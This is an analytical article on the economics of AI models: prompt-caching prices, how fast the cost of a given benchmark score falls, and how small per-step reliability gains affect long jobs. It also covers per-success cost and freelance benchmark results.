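With the same number of tokens, the 50-request task would cost $4.51 on GPT-6.2 Astra, 67 cents more than on Fable 5.2. But a ten-minute wait near the end would add more than a dollar on Fable 5.2 with five-minute storage and nothing on Astra, making Astra cheaper. Which model has better terms depends on whether the agent works without pause or often waits for people and slow programs.

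OpenAI charges 5% of the input price to read cached input on GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol and two GPT-6.1 models, but 10% on most others since GPT-5.6. OpenAI calculates that at the 10% rate, processing the same beginning in ten requests costs 2.15 times as much as processing it once, instead of ten times as much. The 12-hour write needs three requests to pay for itself at either rate, so it suits reference material that staff consult several times a day.

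Both companies charge more for very long requests on some models, and the surcharge also applies to cached text. OpenAI raises the price of a cache read on GPT-6 Astra from $1 to $2 per million tokens when a request passes the length limit. On Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's smallest current model, a cache read costs five times as much when the request has more than 100,000 tokens. Cached tokens count towards that limit, so caching does not help an agent stay below it.

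Default caching settings can fail when the reusable text and the changing text are in the same message. A developer complained on OpenAI's forum, in *Gpt-5.6 prompt caching fails on partial prefixes*, that GPT-5.6 never reused a fixed text of about 40,000 tokens when the question after it changed. Each question cost about 20 cents in input, when reading the text from the cache should have cost 2 cents. The likely cause is that OpenAI by default stores everything up to the end of the latest message, so a stored version that includes one question can't be reused for the next. OpenAI now lets programmers mark where the reusable part ends, which solves the problem.

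### Work that gains little or nothing

Caching saves little when most of the input is used only once. A firm that asks for a summary of each of 10,000 different contracts can reuse its instructions but not the contracts, which make up nearly all of the input. Caching the contracts would raise the bill, since each write costs 25% more than ordinary input. A writer who sends a short request and gets back a long story also saves little, because most of the bill is for output, which caching does not make cheaper.

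Instructions can also be too short to cache, and lengthening them sometimes lowers the bill. If ten requests share 300 tokens of instructions, the customer pays for 3,000 tokens at the ordinary price. OpenAI's minimum for caching is 1,024 tokens. With cached reads charged at 10% of the ordinary price, instructions of that length cost about as much over ten requests as 2,200 ordinary tokens. The customer could therefore pay less by adding useful examples to reach the minimum.

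Requests sent at the same moment miss the cache too. With Anthropic, stored text becomes available only when the first reply begins. If a company sends 100 questions about the same 50,000-token report to Fable 5.2 at once, with caching switched on, it pays for 100 writes, or $50. If it sends one question, waits for the reply to begin and then sends the other 99, it pays for one write and 99 reads, or $1.49.

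Caching a badly arranged prompt can cost more than not caching. If the agent in the 50-request task put the current time at the top of every request, each request would write the whole history to the cache and none would read it back. The bill on Fable 5.2 would be $36.50, compared with $29.60 without caching and $3.85 with a working cache.

### How ignoring caching distorts comparisons

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, but cached reads cost $1 per million tokens on Astra, four times as much as on Fable 5.1. Comparisons based only on the main input and output prices miss this difference. With the same tokens, the 50-request task costs $7.31 on Astra and $4.81 on Fable 5.1. In practice, the two models don't use the same tokens. Artificial Analysis found that Astra generally takes far fewer steps, and it would be cheaper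 than Fable 5.1 if it finished the task in 35 requests or fewer.

Ignoring caching can reverse a cost ranking. Claude Opus 5 costs half as much as Fable 5.1 for input and output, but its cache reads cost twice as much, at $0.50 per million tokens. The table extends the same task to 200 requests.

| Requests | Opus 5, no caching | Fable 5.1, no caching | Opus 5, cached | Fable 5.1, cached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
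| 50 | $18.50 | $37.00 | $3.65 | $4.81 |
| 100 | $62.00 | $124.00 | $9.70 | $10.65 |
| 200 | $224.00 | $448.00 | $29.30 | $26.07 |

Without caching, Fable 5.1 always costs twice as much as Opus 5. With caching, it costs only a third more at 50 requests, and it costs less from 137 requests onwards. A buyer who chose Opus 5 for very long tasks because of its lower list price would pay more for a model with lower scores. Anthropic has since removed this oddity by charging $0.20 for cache reads on both Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2.

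Testers can also get the cost wrong by misreading the usage record that comes with each reply. In Anthropic's records, the "input tokens" field counts only the text after the last cached section. Anthropic gives the example of a request with 100,000 cached tokens and a 50-token question, where the field shows 50. On Fable 5.2, the input for that request costs about 2 cents. A tester who charged all 100,050 tokens at the full price would report 80 cents, and one who counted only the 50 would report 0.04 cents.

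## Separating cheaper performance from more spending per answer

The cost of reaching a particular score can fall while the cost of getting the best available score rises. In Artificial Analysis's November results, GPT-6.2 Sol matched the score of GPT-6 Astra, a model two months older, for 84% less per task. Claude Fable 5.2 set a new top score, but at more than four times Astra's cost.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which prices fall tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computation. The new record then costs ten times as much as the old one. The next table shows such a case with invented numbers.

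| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million output tokens | $50 | $5 |
| Tokens per question for a score of 60% | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Cost per question at 60% | $0.50 | $0.05 |
| Tokens per question for a score of 61% | No model reaches it | 1,000,000 |
| Cost per question at the record score | $0.50 | $5.00 |

Reasoning models sharply increased the number of tokens used per answer. On the same seven benchmarks, OpenAI's o1 wrote more than 44 million tokens and GPT-4o about 5.5 million, according to *Benchmarking Costs Climb*, so the price per token would have had to fall eightfold to keep the output bill level. McFadyen and colleagues found, when they measured reach, that later models also solve harder tasks, which often need more tokens. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by FAR.AI, calls the two trends in its title a challenge for anyone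 evaluating new capabilities. A tester with a fixed budget may not see a new ability until its cost has fallen.

### What a fixed score costs

Luke Emberson and David Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, measured for Epoch AI how the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen. They used five benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, the OTIS Mock AIME mathematics test, FrontierMath, a set of chess puzzles and a set from an undisclosed game. For each score and date, they looked for the cheapest way to reach that score with any model then on sale. They searched across reasoning settings and simulated token budgets, because a model that stops early may still answer enough questions to reach a modest score. They measured cost per question, which reflects both the number of tokens a model uses and their price.

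The cost of reaching a given score fell by an average of 47% a quarter. At that rate, about 8% of the original cost remains after a year (0.53⁴), a 13-fold fall. The rate varied with the subject and with the age of the score (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*).

| | Fall per quarter | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the five benchmarks | 47% | 13-fold |
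| Game puzzles | 39–43% | 7- to 10-fold |
| Mathematics | 50–52% | 16- to 19-fold |
| A score that a model has just reached for the first time | 66% | 75-fold |
| The same score two years later | 32% | 4.7-fold |

Waiting therefore saves most when an ability is new. If a job costs $1,000 when the first capable model appears, and the price falls at the initial rate for three months, the job then costs $340. After two years, waiting another three months saves only about a third. Roodman and Bye suggest that a laboratory can charge a premium until competitors catch up. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese news report on the study, notes that Emberson and Roodman did not test this explanation. It also reports that the slowdown appeared on only three of the five benchmarks.

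The summary's main example is a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond after adjusting for guessing, which corresponds to 81.25% correct answers. Reaching this score cost about $0.30 per question at the start of 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's cheapest GPT-5.6 model, a 725-fold fall when calculated from the unrounded costs.

Roodman and Bye write that OpenAI released o3 on 31 January 2025, but Epoch's own tables give that date for o3-mini and April for o3. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) also has o3-mini entering the price data in February 2025. Either the model's name or the date is wrong, which affects the yearly rate. A 725-fold fall by the end of July 2026 works out at about 80-fold a year if counted from the January date and about 170-fold a year if counted from mid-April.

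OpenAI also cut Luna's price by 80% on 30 July 2026, three weeks after launch. Constellation Research's *OpenAI cuts price of GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra* gives the new prices as 20 cents per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. At those rates, Epoch's figure of $0.0004 covers a question of 200 tokens and about 300 tokens of output. At the old rates, it would have covered the same question and only about 33 tokens of output, so the figure probably uses the new prices. If so, the same answer cost about $0.002 before the cut, and the cut increased the fall in cost from 145-fold to 725-fold.

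At either rate, the example is far from typical. The 13-fold average is the safer figure, but it applies only to a buyer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model. Emberson and Roodman acknowledge that real users do not always do this, and that laboratories may train models specifically for the tests. Their data cover only about three years, and Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* notes that the part of the trend before 2023 is an extrapolation.

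### What the record costs

Gundlach and colleagues, the MIT FutureTech group whose "meek models" argument appeared earlier, measured both trends. They took token prices from archived copies of Artificial Analysis's website from April 2024 to November 2025, always using the cheapest provider. They then multiplied those prices by the number of tokens each model used in Epoch AI's tests. They obtained 138 prices for 93 models on GPQA Diamond, but only 21 prices for 19 models on SWE-bench Verified, where cached input was too large a part of the cost to ignore.

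To find the yearly fall at a constant score, they fitted the equation

log(cost of running the benchmark) = b₀ + b₁ × logit(score) + b₂ × years.

The coefficient b₂ is the yearly change in the logarithm of cost between models with the same score. With logarithms to base 10, a b₂ of −0.73 means the cost of reaching a given score falls by a factor of 10^0.73, or about 5.4, each year. The main sample excludes every model that scored no better than an earlier one and cost no less. The remaining models were on or near the cost-performance frontier when they appeared, and a buyer who cares about price would choose among them.

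| Benchmark | Yearly fall, cost-efficient models | 90% interval | Cost-efficient open-weight models only | All models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 4.6-fold | 3.8-fold |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 4.7-fold | 7.0-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | – | 1.6-fold |

The paper summarises these results as a five- to tenfold fall in costs per year. The evidence for programming is weak because its interval starts below 1, which means costs may have risen.

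Gundlach and colleagues used open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, to estimate how much of the price fall came from better algorithms. Many companies can offer the same open model, so none can charge much more than it costs to run. Open-model prices should therefore follow technical progress more closely than closed-model prices. The hardware cost of a given amount of computation fell by about 30% a year, a factor of 1.43. Dividing the yearly price declines of 4.6 and 4.7 times by 1.43 leaves 3.2 and 3.3, so the researchers attribute roughly a threefold yearly fall to algorithms. This estimate is for the cost of running a model, while the sixfold yearly saving in Ho and colleagues' work is for training.

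The threefold figure describes only the best open models. Across all open models on GPQA Diamond, the cost at a given score fell just 1.2-fold a year, less than cheaper hardware alone would explain. Gundlach and colleagues argue that many developers prioritize other goals, such as speed, over achieving a given score on these tests at the lowest cost.

Over the same period, the cost of running the best-scoring model rose three- to eighteenfold a year, depending on the benchmark. Suppose last year's record cost $1 per question. At the low end of both ranges, matching that record now costs 20 cents per question, while reaching the new record costs $3, or 15 times as much.

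Some record scores were very expensive, and estimates of their cost are uncertain. *The Price of Progress* cites about $3,000 per task for OpenAI's o3 at high effort on the first version of ARC-AGI. But Ord (2025) noted that the benchmark's organisers had raised their estimate for the cheaper setting from $20 to $200 per task, and inferred that the high-effort estimate had risen from $3,000 to about $30,000.

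### How much of the progress came from spending more

If records keep getting more expensive, part of the rise in scores may come from spending and not from better models. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by measuring the yearly gain in logits twice, once from the date alone and once with the cost of the benchmark as a second explanation:

logit(score) = a + b × years + c × log(cost).

If adding cost to the equation shrinks b, part of the apparent progress coincided with higher spending. The paper reports these values of b.

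| Benchmark and sample | Observations | Gain per year, ignoring cost | Gain per year, at constant cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, cost-efficient models | 53 | 1.30 | 0.68 |
| GPQA Diamond, record-setters | 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPQA Diamond, all models | 138 | 0.96 | 0.59 |
| SWE-bench Verified, cost-efficient models | 13 | 1.10 | 0.89 |
| OTIS Mock AIME, cost-efficient models | 42 | 2.60 | 2.20 |
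| OTIS Mock AIME, record-setters | 5 | 2.50 | 3.30 |

The claim that about half of the progress on GPQA Diamond came with higher spending rests on the first row, where the yearly gain falls by 48%, from 1.30 to 0.68 logits, when cost is held constant. A model that started at 50% would reach 79% after a year at the first rate and 66% at the second. In this sample, a model that cost ten times as much scored about 0.57 logits higher at the same date, equivalent to ten months of progress at constant cost. This assumes the paper's logarithms are base 10, the only common base consistent with its results. For this relationship to explain the whole drop in the yearly gain, the typical cost of the models in the sample must have risen about twelvefold a year.

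Among the record-setters, the result disappears. The yearly gain on GPQA is 1.00 whether or not the equation includes cost, so records that were expensive for their date did not score higher than cheap ones. There are only seven observations, but the paper's standard error gives a rough 95% interval of 0.7 to 1.3 for the gain at constant cost. Higher spending could account for up to about a quarter of the progress in these records, but half looks unlikely. On OTIS Mock AIME, which has only five observations, the method fails, because it implies that spending more lowered the record.

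The paper also finds that the record-setters' gain of 1.00 is 48% higher than the cost-efficient models' 0.68. That gap reflects both a different set of models and a different treatment of cost. The same comparison gives 12% for SWE-bench Verified and 14% for OTIS Mock AIME. Within the cost-efficient sample, controlling for cost lowers the yearly gain on those two benchmarks by 19% and 15% respectively. By either measure, spending mattered much less in programming and mathematics than on GPQA Diamond.

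Even for the cost-efficient models, the equation shows correlation, not causation. An expensive model usually has more parameters, is better trained, and writes more tokens than a cheap one of the same date, and the coefficient on cost combines all these effects. To measure the effect of longer answers alone, a tester has to give the same model different budgets, as McFadyen and colleagues did.

### Why estimates run from 5-fold to 900-fold

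A company that spends $100,000 a year on a fixed job would pay $20,000 next year if prices fell fivefold, and $111 if they fell 900-fold. Epoch AI's 2025 study, *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*, found that prices fell between 9- and 900-fold a year on six benchmarks, depending on the score. For GPT-4's level on a set of PhD-level science questions, the fall was 40-fold a year. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* gives a fall of about 73-fold a year for running the Intelligence Index. Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, found a much smaller fall of less than twofold a year in the main analysis.

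| Study | What it prices | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | One token from the cheapest model at a given score | 9- to 900-fold |
| MIRI | A run of the Intelligence Index | About 73-fold |
| Emberson and Roodman | One question, answered the cheapest way | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A run of one benchmark by cost-efficient models | 5- to 12-fold |
| Zhu | One token at a given capability, across the models on sale | 1.4- to 2.4-fold |

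Measuring price per token instead of per answer can exaggerate how much the price of a given score has fallen. If the token price for that score drops 40-fold but the new model writes eight times as many tokens, an answer becomes only five times cheaper. Epoch's 2025 study used token prices, and Gundlach and colleagues give this as one reason their own figures are lower.

The choice of score matters at least as much. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31-fold a year for models in the top range of GPQA scores, but only 1.7-fold for those in the lowest. Models usually reached the high scores only recently, so prices at those scores are still dropping from their initial peak. Converting a drop over a short period into a yearly rate magnifies it. A tenfold fall within four months becomes 1,000-fold a year, although nobody has observed prices fall that far. Epoch warned that the fastest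 falls in its 2025 study had all occurred in the most recent year and might not last.

The choice of which equation to fit can produce a gap of this kind from a single dataset. Gundlach and colleagues' equation for cost gives a 5.3-fold yearly fall on GPQA Diamond. Their equation for the score, solved for the change in cost that would hold the score steady, gives 10^(0.68/0.57), or about 16-fold. The two would agree if score, date and cost were perfectly related, but each equation treats the scatter as error in a different variable. The true figure may lie between them, so the difference between 5-fold and 13-fold may not be meaningful.

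Zhu's rates are much lower because they cover the market as a whole. A laboratory normally leaves a model's price unchanged and puts improvements into its next model, at a similar price, so each model's own list price fell by only 7% a year from January 2025 to July 2026. Zhu then compared models of equal capability, using a scale built from 64 benchmarks, and found that the price per token had fallen 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Half of that fall came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The capability-adjusted index did not fall from January to July 2026.

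Looking only at the cheapest models closes little of the gap between 40% and Epoch's 13-fold. The lowest token price for any model above the January 2025 median of capability fell only 1.6-fold a year. This may be largely because such models were already common and cheap, like those in Gundlach and colleagues' lowest range. Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task, but had token counts from only one date and for only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's cost frontier. The results do not show whether that price rose or fell, so they neither support nor contradict the 13-fold figure.

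Zhu's estimate has a weakness similar to the spacing problem on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Six of the benchmarks that link older models to newer ones showed signs of contamination. Removing them left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998. But a price index also depends on the distances between models, and under one of Zhu's corrections for measurement error, removing the six benchmarks shrank the yearly fall in price from 2.1-fold to 1.4-fold.

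The right rate for budgeting depends mostly on how often the buyer reconsiders its choice of model. A firm that keeps the same model for years should expect about Zhu's 7%. A firm that retests the available models every quarter, for a job that a benchmark represents well, can hope for five- to thirteenfold. The 900-fold rate describes particular scores in a particular year, so no firm should plan on it.

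### Does the cost of longer answers last?

In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Toby Ord argues that reasoning models have changed the economics of progress. Reinforcement learning improves a model largely by teaching it to use longer answers productively. The laboratory pays for that training once, but customers pay for the longer answers every time. Suppose a laboratory spends an extra $100 million on training and the model answers 10 billion questions. The training adds 1 cent to the cost of each answer, and less if more people use the model. If longer answers add 5 cents each, the same 10 billion questions cost an extra $500 million, and the added cost per answer doesn't fall with more use.

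Ord's evidence comes from two charts that OpenAI published with o1. On AIME, a mathematics competition, a hundredfold increase in computation per answer raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. Measured in logits, the gains are 2.77 and 1.37. Because the gain from training is about half as large, matching the gain from longer answers takes two hundredfold increases, or 10,000 times as much training. The abstract of the preprint, *How well does reinforcement learning scale?*, adds that such increases in training were possible only because laboratories had started from very little. Once they become impractical, most further gains from this kind of training will require answers that are longer by orders of magnitude.

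Replying in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain agrees that a newly possible task can be expensive and that models often manage it by writing longer answers, but argues that the cost then falls quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 at low effort needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold over those eight months, which is a rate of about fivefold a year.

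Denain gives several reasons for such savings. Laboratories train small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones, a technique called distillation, and train models to reason more concisely. They also write software that generates each token with less computation, and they buy better chips. If costs fell tenfold a year, the top of Denain's range, a job that cost $50,000 when models could first do it would cost $500 two years later.

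Denain also doubts the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI left the numbers off the computation axis, the charts have few points, and a better training method can change the slope. In one study of reinforcement learning, a newer method gained more than twice as much as an older one from the same increase in computation, though the experiments were far smaller than o1's training.

Later evidence favors Denain on this point. Ord's reading of the charts implies that progress should slow sharply when spending per answer is held constant. On OTIS Mock AIME, a test modelled on the competition in Ord's charts, Gundlach and colleagues found that holding cost constant slowed progress among cost-efficient models by only 15%. They suggest that reinforcement learning helped there without directly making answers more expensive. The GPQA Diamond result is closer to what Ord would expect.

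Denain gives caveats that limit the reply, though. Below some size, a model may be unable to do general agentic work however well a laboratory distils it. Heavily distilled models also seem more brittle, and they do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so the measured fall in cost may overstate the fall for real work.

How long a buyer pays more also depends on the performance they need. If a new record score costs ten times as much as the last one, its price falls to the old level in about eleven months if prices drop 13-fold a year, and in about seventeen if they drop fivefold. A buyer who needs only that score pays extra for a limited time. But if a new record arrives every year at ten times the cost of the last, a buyer who always wants the best pays ten times more each year, even though older scores get cheaper.

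The same dispute arises over agents. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord pointed out that METR's graph of ever longer tasks leaves out what the models cost to run, and found moderate evidence that the cost per hour of work was rising exponentially. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reached the opposite conclusion by comparing the cost of a model with the cost of a person doing the same task. A task that takes a person ten times as long will usually take a model more tokens too. If the model costs $3 for a job worth $100 of human time and $30 for one worth $1,000, its cost has grown tenfold but is still 3% of the human cost.

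The analysis found no rise in this ratio across successive frontier models for tasks at the edge of each model's ability. When it capped spending at 1/32 of the human cost, the length of task that models could complete still doubled about every three months. If longer tasks had required spending an ever larger share of the human wage, the cap should have slowed this trend markedly. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* allows for exceptions, such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably relied on using much more computation productively. On METR's mostly software-based tasks, then, spending has risen more because the tasks are larger than because the models are worse value.

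### Do investors subsidise the fall?

All of these studies measure prices, which companies can set below cost. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's summary, the reader Nils H. Lehr objected that investors have covered large losses at AI companies, so part of the fall in prices may reflect a subsidy to users. Lehr expected the curve to be much flatter if Epoch added those losses to the price.

A subsidy makes prices fall faster than costs only if it grows as a share of cost. If customers paid half the true cost in 2023 and still pay half in 2026, prices and costs have fallen at the same rate. At 13-fold a year, prices fall about 2,200-fold in three years. If prices covered the full cost at the start but only half at the end, the true cost fell 1,100-fold, or 10-fold a year. If they now cover a tenth, it fell 220-fold, or 6-fold a year. So even with an extreme subsidy, falling costs would account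 for most of the three-year price drop on a logarithmic scale. Subsidies matter much more over short periods. A company that starts selling at half of cost doubles the factor by which its price falls that year.

Lehr's proposed correction would also go too far if it added all operating losses. Those losses can include spending on research and on training future models, which is not part of the cost of answering today's questions. Outsiders rarely know whether the price covers the cost of running the model, which is the narrower question.

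Open-weight models offer an indirect test of whether subsidies explain falling prices, because hosting companies with many rivals have little reason to keep selling someone else's model at a loss. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* found that prices for openly licensed models fell significantly more slowly than prices overall. In *The Price of Progress*, open-weight prices fell 4.6-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, compared with 5.3-fold overall, and 4.7-fold on OTIS Mock AIME, compared with 11.7-fold overall. Shrinking profit margins, growing subsidies and faster technical progress at the closed laboratories could each explain the difference, and the intervals are wide enough that some of it could be noise. Still, prices fell nearly fivefold a year for open-weight models, where subsidies are least likely.

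Token counts provide another check because a subsidy doesn't reduce the number of tokens a model needs. The drop from 43 million to 5 million tokens for OpenAI's models on FrontierMath therefore reflects better models or better settings.

A single price cut is harder to judge. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) attributes Luna's 80% cut to more efficient systems, which GPT-5.6 had helped to improve. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) notes that cheaper Chinese open-weight models had also put OpenAI under pressure. The price of the mid-range Terra fell by only 20%, and the flagship Sol became faster at the same price. Efficiency gains may differ between the three models, but the largest cut came where customers could most easily switch to a cheap rival, so competition probably influenced how OpenAI distributed the savings.

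If a subsidized price covers half of the provider's costs, ending the subsidy would double the price. At Epoch's average rate of price decline, that increase would be canceled in about three months, or in five to six months for a score that models first reached two years ago.

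## Working out what a better score is worth in real work

A buyer who knows what each extra point of score costs still has to decide what it is worth. It may be worth almost nothing on a short job that someone will check anyway, but on a long job, a gain too small to stand out in a table of launch results can make the difference between the model finishing and failing to finish.

### Small gains on long jobs

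Suppose a job has H steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the result. If the steps are independent, the model completes the job with probability pᴴ. Setting this to 50% and solving for H gives the length of job that the model completes half the time:

H = ln(0.5)/ln(p).

| Success per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 90% of the time | Chance of completing 100 steps |
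|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 1 | 0.003% |
| 95% | 14 | 2 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 69 | 10 | 37% |
| 99.5% | 138 | 21 | 61% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 | 90% |

Raising the success rate per step, p, from 99% to 99.9% adds less than a point to the score but lets the model do jobs ten times as long. When p is close to 1, the number of steps in a job the model completes half the time is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles the length. A buyer who needs nine jobs in ten to succeed has to settle for jobs less than a sixth of that length.

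In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula to argue that short tests understate progress. If a model family's success rate per step rose from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92%, 96%, 98% and 99%, each gain would be smaller than the last, but the length of job it completed half the time would double with each one, from 1 step to 64.

The researchers then tested real models on long tasks. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, so it tests only whether a model can keep following simple instructions without making a mistake.

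The first experiment used Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which answered without written reasoning. All but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. With a constant 99% accuracy per step, it would have had about a 50% chance of getting through 69. Larger models got through many more turns than small ones, and the benefit of size did not appear to shrink, although no family had more than four sizes to compare.

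Part of the shortfall came from the models' own earlier mistakes. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the conversation history, accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of wrong totals rose. Very large models such as Kimi K2 were nearly perfect at turn 100 if the history was correct, but they too got worse when it contained errors. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong.

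In the last experiment, each model received all the words in one request, and the researchers searched for the longest list it could add with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 reached 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, these lengths imply that GPT-5 got about 99.990% of the steps right and Claude 4 Sonnet about 99.948%. That difference of 0.04 percentage points is far too small for an ordinary benchmark to detect, but it let GPT-5 add a list five times as long.

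### What the formula leaves out

Real jobs break both of the formula's assumptions. Errors are not independent, since the planted mistakes show that one error can lead to more. Steps also differ in difficulty. If a model succeeds 99.9% of the time on each of 99 steps but only half the time on the hundredth, it completes 45% of its jobs. Reducing the error rate on the 99 easy steps to a tenth would raise this only to about 50%, while improving the hard step from 50% to 90% would raise it to 82%.

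Models can also recover from some errors. A programming agent, for example, can run its tests and fix the mistakes they reveal. If it slips on 1% of steps but repairs nine out of ten slips, only one step in a thousand ends in a lasting error, and it has a 50% chance of completing 693 steps without one. Better self-checking can therefore help as much as a tenfold drop in the error rate, but a test made of single questions would not measure it.

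Sinha and colleagues present the formula as an illustration, and acknowledge that doing well on their adding task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. The formula explains why a small gain can matter a great deal, but a buyer has to measure success on whole jobs to find out whether a particular upgrade makes that much difference.

### The cost of a correct result

A buyer who knows a model's success rate on whole jobs can calculate the cost of each correct result. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) divides the cost of one attempt by the probability that it succeeds. A model that succeeds half the time needs two independent attempts on average, so each correct result costs twice as much as an attempt. If a model never succeeds, the cost per correct result is infinite, and the buyer has to hire a person.

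They applied the idea to ten models from 2024 and early 2025. For each problem, they used the lower of the model's cost per correct answer and an expert's estimated fee. On two-digit addition, OpenAI's o1 cost about 400 times as much as the small open model Llama-3.1-8B. On AIME competition problems, the average was $2.85 with o1 available and $15.33 with the small model, because the expert had to do far more of the work.

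Their basic formula has no term for checking, but someone usually has to inspect every attempt, including the failures. The expected cost of a correct result is then

(cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) / success rate.

Suppose a cheap model costs $0.50 per attempt and succeeds 60% of the time, while an expensive one costs $3.50 and succeeds 80% of the time.

| Cost of each check | Cheap model, per correct result | Expensive model, per correct result |
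|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0.83 | $4.38 |
| $2 | $4.17 | $6.88 |
| $8.50 | $15.00 | $15.00 |
| $20 | $34.17 | $29.38 |
| $50 | $84.17 | $66.88 |

If an automatic test checks the work for free, the cheap model is easily the better value, even though it fails twice as often. The expensive model becomes the better value once each check costs more than $8.50, or eight and a half minutes of someone's time at $60 an hour. So the cheap model can be the better choice for a programmer with good tests, and the expensive one for a law firm whose partners read every draft.

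Tests on web-programming tasks in Ruby on Rails give a real example. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) ran each model 63 times, on 21 tasks.

| Model | Successful runs | Total cost | Cost per success | Median time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58 | $75 | $1.29 | 5.4 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5 | 58 | $120 | $2.07 | 9.7 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57 | $146 | $2.56 | 6.8 minutes |

Fable 5.1 did not improve on Opus 5's success rates, but each success cost 38% less and took little more than half the time.

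The results also show a limit of the formula. Fable 5.1 passed 20 of the 21 tasks at least once, so if each task was run three times, three of its five failures were on the same task. If attempts were independent, a model with a 92% success rate would fail all three attempts on about one task in 2,000. Paying for more attempts at a task the model cannot do wastes money. The formula still works as an average over many different tasks, where a firm divides its total spending by the number of usable results.

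A more realistic policy is often to try once and give failures to a person. If the person charges h per task, the expected cost per task is the cost of the attempt and the check, plus h times the failure rate. In the example, the expensive model costs $3 more per attempt but leaves 20% of tasks to the person instead of 40%, so it is cheaper overall when h is more than $15. The cost of checking no longer affects the choice, because the buyer checks one attempt per task with either model.

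### When nobody notices the failure

All of this assumes checks catch every failure. Suppose each check costs $2 but misses one bad result in ten, and the buyer retries until a result passes. Then 6.3% of the cheap model's accepted results are wrong, compared with 2.4% of the expensive model's. The cheap model would always be the better choice if the $2 checks were perfect, but with these checks the expensive model is better when an undetected mistake costs more than about $73. If an undetected mistake costs $1,000, the total cost per accepted result is about $66 with the cheap model and $31 with the expensive one.

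The buyer may not see this cost, because it often falls on whoever receives the work. Jones (2025), in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*, reports a survey of 1,150 American workers by the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford's Social Media Lab. In the previous month, 40% had received poor AI-generated work that they or a colleague then had to redo. The survey's organisers estimated the loss at $9 million a year for a company with 10,000 workers, or $75 per worker per month. This is a rough estimate based on workers' own reports, and BetterUp sells services to employers. But even a third of that amount would exceed the price of a $20 monthly subscription.

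### Freelance projects: the Remote Labor Index

The success rates in these calculations should come from work that resembles the buyer's own. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, audio and data analysis. Each project includes a client's brief, the input files and the work a paid professional delivered. Human judges compare the model's work with the professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which they judge the model's work to be at least as good.

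The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. The later scores up to Fable 5 come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic published the last four scores with Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

| Model | Score | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus (October 2025) | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
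| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra differ by a single project, but Fable 5.2's 20-point lead is almost five times its standard error. Anthropic ran Fable 5.2 at high effort and the others at their highest setting, so extra effort is unlikely to explain the lead. The upgrade from Fable 5.1 to 5.2 raised the score on Humanity's Last Exam by only 8.6 points but more than doubled the number of acceptable results on freelance projects.

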